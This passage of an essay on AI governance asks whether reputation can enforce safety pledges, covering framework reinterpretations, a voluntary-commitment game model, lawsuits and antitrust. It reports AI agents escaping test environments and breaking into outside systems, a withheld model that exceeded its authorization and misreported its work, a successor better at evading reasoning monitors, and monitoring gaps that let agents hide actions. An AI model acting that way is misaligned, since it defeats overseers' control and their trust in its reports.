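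Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of companies' safety policies, is less forgiving. Just before California's transparency law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to satisfy it. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore stayed in the policy it could drop without legal consequences. Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

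Both sides have a point, but neither position supports the claim that reputation can replace law. Either the company with the best safety reputation in the industry decided it could bear the embarrassment of dropping a real pledge, or the pledge was never real and the public had been relying on a restraint that did not exist.

Measurable harm to Anthropic is hard to find. Some researchers trust it less, as Williams and Freund note, and a few may have turned down jobs there without telling anyone. But four days after the change, Anthropic's app topped Apple's download chart because of the company's dispute with the Defense Department, and in July the company got the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. In November it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

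### How other developers bent their rules

Gallagher describes three cases at other companies, all of which turn on what a rule means.

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as highly capable at hacking. Under the company's framework, that classification appears to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the rule and found it unambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement before the release.

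Google has promised a new risk evaluation whenever an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said the evaluation of the older model still applied, then that Google had run further tests and found the upgrade safe. Those tests may have been good, but outsiders could not see them. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which suggests that people had been using a new model since the upgrade.

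xAI had a rule that even a hurried reader could check. Its framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

Meta, which Gallagher does not cover, reserved the strictest response in its February 2025 framework for a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophic attack possible. An unacceptable model could therefore become acceptable if a rival released something similar. OpenAI's April 2025 framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each clause is reasonable by itself, since holding back a model may achieve little if the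 same ability is already on sale elsewhere, but together they could let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

Gallagher does not report that any of these companies lost customers, staff or investors over the episodes. A small loss could easily have gone unnoticed in such fast-growing businesses.

### When rivals fail at the same time

The disputes over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all arose within three weeks of one another. In July both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR investigated the first case and then the second.

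People punish a company largely by moving to a better one. Suppose a customer rates two developers at 80 for safety and would switch for a difference of 20 points. A developer that falls to 50 alone loses the customer, but if its rival also falls to 50, it keeps the customer, who is now much less safe.

When two companies fail at the same time, the cause is also harder to judge. Both may have been careless, or nobody may yet know how to contain such agents. In the second case, neither company can fairly be blamed for lacking skill, but both can be asked why they carried on. Their decision to do so suggests the need for an industry-wide rule, which customers choosing between two suppliers cannot impose.

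### A model in which voluntary pledges work

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues make a more hopeful argument in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In their model, two developers race for an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either pays 1 for safety precautions or skips them and moves one and a half times as fast. The two share an income of 4 a round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins 10,000. A developer that skips the precautions may have a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

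If the chance of disaster is 60%, the payoffs work out as follows, averaged over the rounds.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Reckless developer earns | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being reckless, whatever its rival does, even though it will probably lose everything. But two careful developers earn 51 each, while two reckless ones earn 31 each. With these values, each developer's own interest conflicts with their joint interest when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, careful development tends to prevail without help. Below that range, two reckless developers earn more than two careful ones, so Han and colleagues count recklessness as the better outcome for society.

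They then let the developers agree beforehand to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both want it. A developer can follow one of five strategies:

- It commits and keeps its word, but leaves punishment to others.
- It commits, keeps its word and punishes a partner that cheats.
- It commits and then cheats.
- It refuses to commit but is careful anyway.
- It refuses to commit and is reckless.

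Honest developers that want an agreement act recklessly if the rival refuses one. Punishment slows a cheat down, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main examples. It also slows the punisher, which normally moves at 1. A punisher that loses 0.3 still moves at 0.7, faster than the cheat, but one that loses 1 stops completely and the cheat overtakes it.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns most. In the lower part of the risk range where interests conflict, most developers come to commit and punish. At higher risks, most are careful without an agreement. When the risk is low, most refuse to commit, and nobody punishes them for taking risks. If punishing is expensive, some cheats survive. The results are much the same when an outside institution, such as the European Union, punishes instead.

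In the model, sanctions stop a developer from signing an agreement and then breaking it. A developer that never signs faces no sanction, but it gains little by refusing because the developers that wanted an agreement will then be reckless too. Safety therefore depends partly on careful developers being ready to stop being careful if others refuse to sign, which resembles Anthropic's present attitude to its most expensive safeguards.

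This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that a developer always sees its rival cheat and can respond in the next round, whereas outsiders took months to learn of some of the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is that a punisher can cut the cheater's speed by two thirds. No frontier developer can do that to another, though a chipmaker might be able to do something similar. The third is that "careful" keeps the same meaning throughout the race, so nobody can escape punishment by rewriting the pledge.

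In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. When the chance of disaster is 30%, two reckless developers earn about 54 each and two careful ones earn about 51, so recklessness counts as socially preferable in the model. If a disaster could also kill members of the public, the extra 3 would be a poor reason to prefer recklessness. The developers also learn by copying one another over many races, which would be impossible if the first disaster ended the industry.

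Han and colleagues say the approach gives broadly the same results with more than two developers. They also expect legal contracts to make developers keep their agreements. Developers would choose whether to join their scheme but would have to comply once they did, which makes it much closer to a contract with penalties than to the White House Accord.

### The pauses of 2026

Frontier developers sometimes held back in 2026, so a theory of their behavior must explain restraint as well as recklessness. In August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming,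 it blocked internet access, had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

Security is the simplest explanation. A company whose agents keep escaping has good reason to stop and fix its security even if no outsider ever hears about the escapes. OpenAI's own rules may also have contributed. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that when a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had placed its Astra model at that level on 1 September, and California law gave it a reason to take its rules seriously. Fear for its reputation probably mattered too, but the other reasons could explain the decision without it.

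The September pause lasted less than two weeks, and the public learned only on 23 October that it had ended. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

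Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It had disclosed its own models' break-ins a month before, so the same mixture of motives could explain these decisions. Both companies paused after agents had attacked outsiders and the public knew about it. The pauses show that a developer will stop after an accident, which is easier than stopping because of a worrying test result.

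### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the model was a finished product. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

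Those are safety problems, but a business customer would also notice and object to an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports the result. Fear of losing customers may have played a part in the decision. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only other people.

The delay was not very expensive either. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and in October it released the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra at half its predecessor's price. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. The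 new model may be a great improvement on the one OpenAI withheld, but it seems to report its work less honestly than the one already on sale.

Investors' reactions are difficult to interpret. By 17 November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 11% less than it had reportedly sought in late September, and had put off its public listing until the following year. Investors could have been worried about its accidents, lawsuits, or its slower releases, and if the slower releases lowered the valuation, investors were penalizing caution.

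### Matching a rival's promise

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. Reputation is the most natural explanation for Altman's promise, because no law required it and refusing would have made OpenAI look worse than its closest rival. A pledge is also easier to keep when a rival matches it, since neither company falls behind the other by doing so.

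Carrying out the promise took longer. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving METR this access. OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and later accounts of the pilot agreement.

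| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, data and records for agreed questions |
| Talking to employees | They may share almost anything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
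| Publication | Anthropic cannot forbid it but can ask for redactions in set categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. These replies would be fair for a pilot program, which is not what Altman promised.

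Anthropic's arrangements also have a weakness, because its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid by it directly. In an open letter mentioned by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Legal and political pressure may also explain what OpenAI did in November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. California also sued the company on the day of the announcement. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI said only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the Accord. The lawsuit cannot have started the process, because OpenAI was already finalising contracts with assessors in early October, according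 to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But the company had known for weeks that the state was investigating.

The two companies' terms are now public, so critics can say exactly what OpenAI would have to change to match Anthropic's. They could start by asking OpenAI to let employees talk to assessors without prior approval.

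## Where reputation depends on law

By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing. It had admitted to more than 80 when California's attorney general investigated, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). People who relied on the company's public statements could have known of at most about a third of the incidents. Reputational pressure often depends on the law to expose such information, although the law can also hinder that pressure.

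### What the law can bring into the open

A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, and a judge can punish someone who defies it. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served one on OpenAI on 30 September but did not get everything he wanted. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office accuses the company of responding with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

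A customer whose question was answered only with blog posts could do little more than complain. The state can ask a judge to order fuller answers, and its lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath during the case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

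Laws that require regular reports can expose problems before an accident. The US government published its first figures on factories' toxic releases in 1989. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the companies named lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors may have worried about future fines rather than the neighbours' health, but they could react only because the figures were published.

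California's reporting rules for AI are less useful for enforcing norms through reputation. Developers report critical incidents to a state office, which will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so customers will learn that incidents happened but not which companies were involved.

### Protecting people who talk

Employees who expose wrongdoing often suffer for it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees who revealed a fraud under their own names, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a federal law lets whistleblowers share the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap suggests that legal rewards can persuade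 people to speak, though health care differs in other ways too.

California's transparency act bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff for warning about a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and protects warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not generally cover conversations with journalists or outside assessors. If OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak over his contact with METR, the act might not help him. His earlier warnings inside the company might be protected, but only if they concerned a catastrophic risk.

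Most other whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. An engineer who reveals that a company skipped a test may have no protection if only a voluntary pledge required the test.

Courts also enforce confidentiality agreements, so a former employee may have to pay damages for revealing a secret. A federal statute lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but this again does little for someone reporting a breach of an unwritten norm.

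A critic who gets a fact wrong can face a defamation suit. American law makes these suits hard for prominent people and companies to win, because they generally have to prove that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. English law usually makes the critic prove that the statement was true. Even a critic who would win may be unable to afford the lawyers, and so may write vaguely about "concerns" instead of saying that a company skipped a test. But defamation law also discourages false accusations, which makes the accusations that critics do make easier to believe.

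### When a broken pledge becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It can therefore act against a company for breaking a promise that no law required the company to make.

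The usual remedy for a first offence is an order to stop. In 2020, for example, the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of falsely claiming that it used end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from accessing its customers' calls. Zoom paid no fine and settled by agreeing to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years.

A second offence can be much more expensive. Facebook promised the FTC in a 2011 settlement that it would stop misleading users about privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking the order that came out of that settlement. Its shares rose when the press reported the amount, apparently because investors had feared something worse.

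An AI company that publicly promised a test before every release, and skipped one, could face the same kind of case. But the FTC would have to show that customers cared about the promise when they chose the product. That is easy for a promise to protect their data but harder for a promise to run a biosecurity test, which is meant to protect strangers. Deception law is therefore partly limited, as reputation is, by what customers care about. It also cannot stop a company from announcing that it will no longer keep a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

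Another difficulty is that companies may respond by promising less. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over its public claims about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. California's highest court let the case proceed in 2002, even though Nike had made many of the claims in press releases and letters rather than advertisements. Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, but it also withheld a social responsibility report because of the lawsuit.

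The Accord's vague wording protects its signatories in a similar way. A legislature can limit this problem by requiring specific statements. California's transparency act, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids them to make materially false statements about following those frameworks, so developers cannot escape liability by saying nothing.

### The federal inquiry and the California suit

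The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). It subpoenaed both companies two weeks later, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency wanted marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Investigators need both kinds of evidence to compare a company's claims with its conduct.

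*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found a violation or what it might do about one. The inquiry may depend on politics. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, and President Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax.

California went further on 16 November by suing OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its operating company. The first claim relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If he can prove this, OpenAI's failure to follow its own safety rules will have become part of a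 court case.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by a whole community. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that people who use connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments, and that the possible harm from such testing outweighs its value. This claim could protect the people reputation protects least, those who have never dealt with OpenAI or read its promises. But American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. For example, Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the sale of opioid painkillers.

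Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what a judge counts as a violation:

- If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the penalty is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000.
- If the violations are misleading statements that reached a million customers, it is 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500, or $5 billion.

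OpenAI could pay the first amount out of a few minutes' revenue, but the second would matter even to a company of its size. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each misleading communication about a medical implant as a separate violation at $1,250.

Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. These steps may persuade a judge that a court order against OpenAI is no longer necessary, but they do not address the accusation that its earlier assurances were false.

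Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of putting growth ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida's case mostly concerns harm to users, but it shows that a state can sue a chief executive by name, whereas reputational pressure in AI has seldom targeted one that way.

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Californian law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs cannot collect the $2,500 penalties, and since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property themselves,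 which the state does not have to do.

### Why rivals may not shun a firm together

Competitors who agree not to deal with someone may be breaking competition law, even if they want to punish bad behaviour. The classic American case is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers in the Guild were angry that manufacturers sold cheap copies of their designs, which was legal. They agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies, and some 12,000 retailers signed up to the scheme. The Guild inspected shops, held hearings to decide whether a dress was a copy, and circulated the names of shops that refused to cooperate.

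This was multilateral punishment with good detection and a clear penalty, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FTC's order to stop it. The Court objected that the Guild had set itself up as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals. It said the boycott would not have been justified even if every state had treated copying as a wrong.

A good motive does not necessarily make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. But later cases treat many joint rules less harshly. Judges now usually weigh a rule's benefits against its harm to competition, and they condemn a boycott automatically only in certain cases, such as when powerful rivals cut off something a competitor needs.

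Each chipmaker or cloud company may generally decide for itself to stop serving a reckless developer. If they agree to do so together, they run a legal risk, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. The law therefore leaves the second-order free-riding problem in place, since each supplier has to give up the developer's business without knowing whether the others will do the same.

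### The exemption developers wanted

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies could cooperate without one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI had already been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which he compared to digging a moat against new competitors.

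Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the industry wanted. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes a request for a broad one that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would only let companies share information about specified dangers, including loss of control and biological threats.

Sharing such information is probably already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 federal statement that companies can usually exchange technical warnings about cyberattacks. Stanley Woodward, a Justice Department official, also offered to meet any developer with a concern. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*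 (2026) describes a lawsuit, reported in September, that accuses the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers.

The agreement that would do most to slow a race therefore carries the most legal risk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and it could help large companies keep out small ones. A statute that slowed every developer would avoid much of the problem because no company would need to trust its rivals. Companies can generally lobby together for such a statute without breaking competition law.

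### Whether law and self-policing strengthen each other

Companies sometimes behave better to discourage lawmakers from acting. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett tested this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals.

The threat of legislation has to be credible to motivate developers. Suppose a new statute would cost a developer $1 billion a year, and voluntary audits would reduce its chance of passing from 40% to 30%. The audits would save an expected $100 million a year, so the developer might pay that much for them. If a president has promised to block the statute and its chance of passing is only 2%, even eliminating that chance would save an expected $20 million a year.

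In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and examined whether those that had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency complied better afterwards. The agency reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected a problem.

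Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The facilities chose whether to take part, so some of the differences may be due to their managers rather than to regulators. Still, the result does not favour the Accord, because its signatories face little federal inspection and one of its purposes may be to prevent more.

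Research on contracts also suggests that formal rules and trust can work together. For *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers who bought computing services from outside suppliers. Managers with more detailed contracts tended to have closer, more trusting relationships with their suppliers, and those who had both were more satisfied. A contract can make trust safer by settling in advance what happens if something goes wrong. But people may also write better contracts with suppliers they already trust, and the strangers an AI model might hurt have no contract.

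A badly chosen penalty can weaken a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment in which some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents a small amount for collecting their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy. A penalty of $2,500 per escaped agent might have the same effect on a frontier developer, but a court order to stop testing would not, because the developer could not pay to continue.

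### The case for trying reputation first

Reputation can work faster than a court. OpenAI abandoned its threat to former employees' shares within days in 2024, while California took four months to sue over Hugging Face and may wait years for a judgment. But OpenAI moved quickly because a reporter had obtained the documents. Courts can also act quickly in urgent cases, when judges issue temporary orders.

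Experts may also make better judgments than legislators, who might write a poor safety test into law and take years to correct it. But Congress could instead require an independent inspection and let specialists update the methods, much as the nuclear regulator left many details to the industry's own inspectors. This arrangement would still require officials who could recognise a bad inspection, and they would be expensive to hire.

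Reputation crosses borders more easily than a court order. A Brazilian bank can stop using an American model because its developer has a poor reputation, and an Indian researcher can turn down a job in California for the same reason. But the European Union can also regulate an American developer that sells in Europe. And a Chinese developer whose customers and staff are mostly Chinese may lose little when Americans disapprove of it.

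The most serious worry is that the government will make bad rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and large AI developers could afford to comply with complicated requirements that would ruin a start-up. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic also shows that officials may punish a company for being too cautious. But the largest companies can turn voluntary rules to their own benefit at least as easily, since the Accord lets them write the standards and hire the auditors. And the Defense Department did not need an AI safety statute to pressure Anthropic, so leaving safety to reputation would not have prevented that.

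### Between states without a treaty

Governments also have reputations. If one breaks its word, others may be less willing to trade technology, share intelligence or make another agreement with it. Without a treaty, and often even with one, withholding this cooperation is most of what one state can do to punish another short of economic sanctions or force.

Nuclear testing shows that such pressure can support a norm with little legal backing. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not. Yet from 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device. A network of monitoring stations makes a test very hard to hide. The established nuclear powers also had less need to test, since they already had working weapons and could simulate explosions on computers.

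By contrast, the ban on biological weapons combined strong law with weak detection. It became binding in 1975 but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989.

AI training resembles the second case more closely. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not what model is inside it or whether anyone tested the model. A government that expects AI to decide the military balance may also care little about its future reputation, like a company that expects to win the race.

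Some promises would be easier to check. Governments could agree to warn one another promptly when an AI agent escapes and attacks foreign computers. The victim can sometimes detect such an attack, as Hugging Face did, and would then know whether the warning had come. If a government broke a promise to test every model carefully before using it, other countries would have no such evidence.
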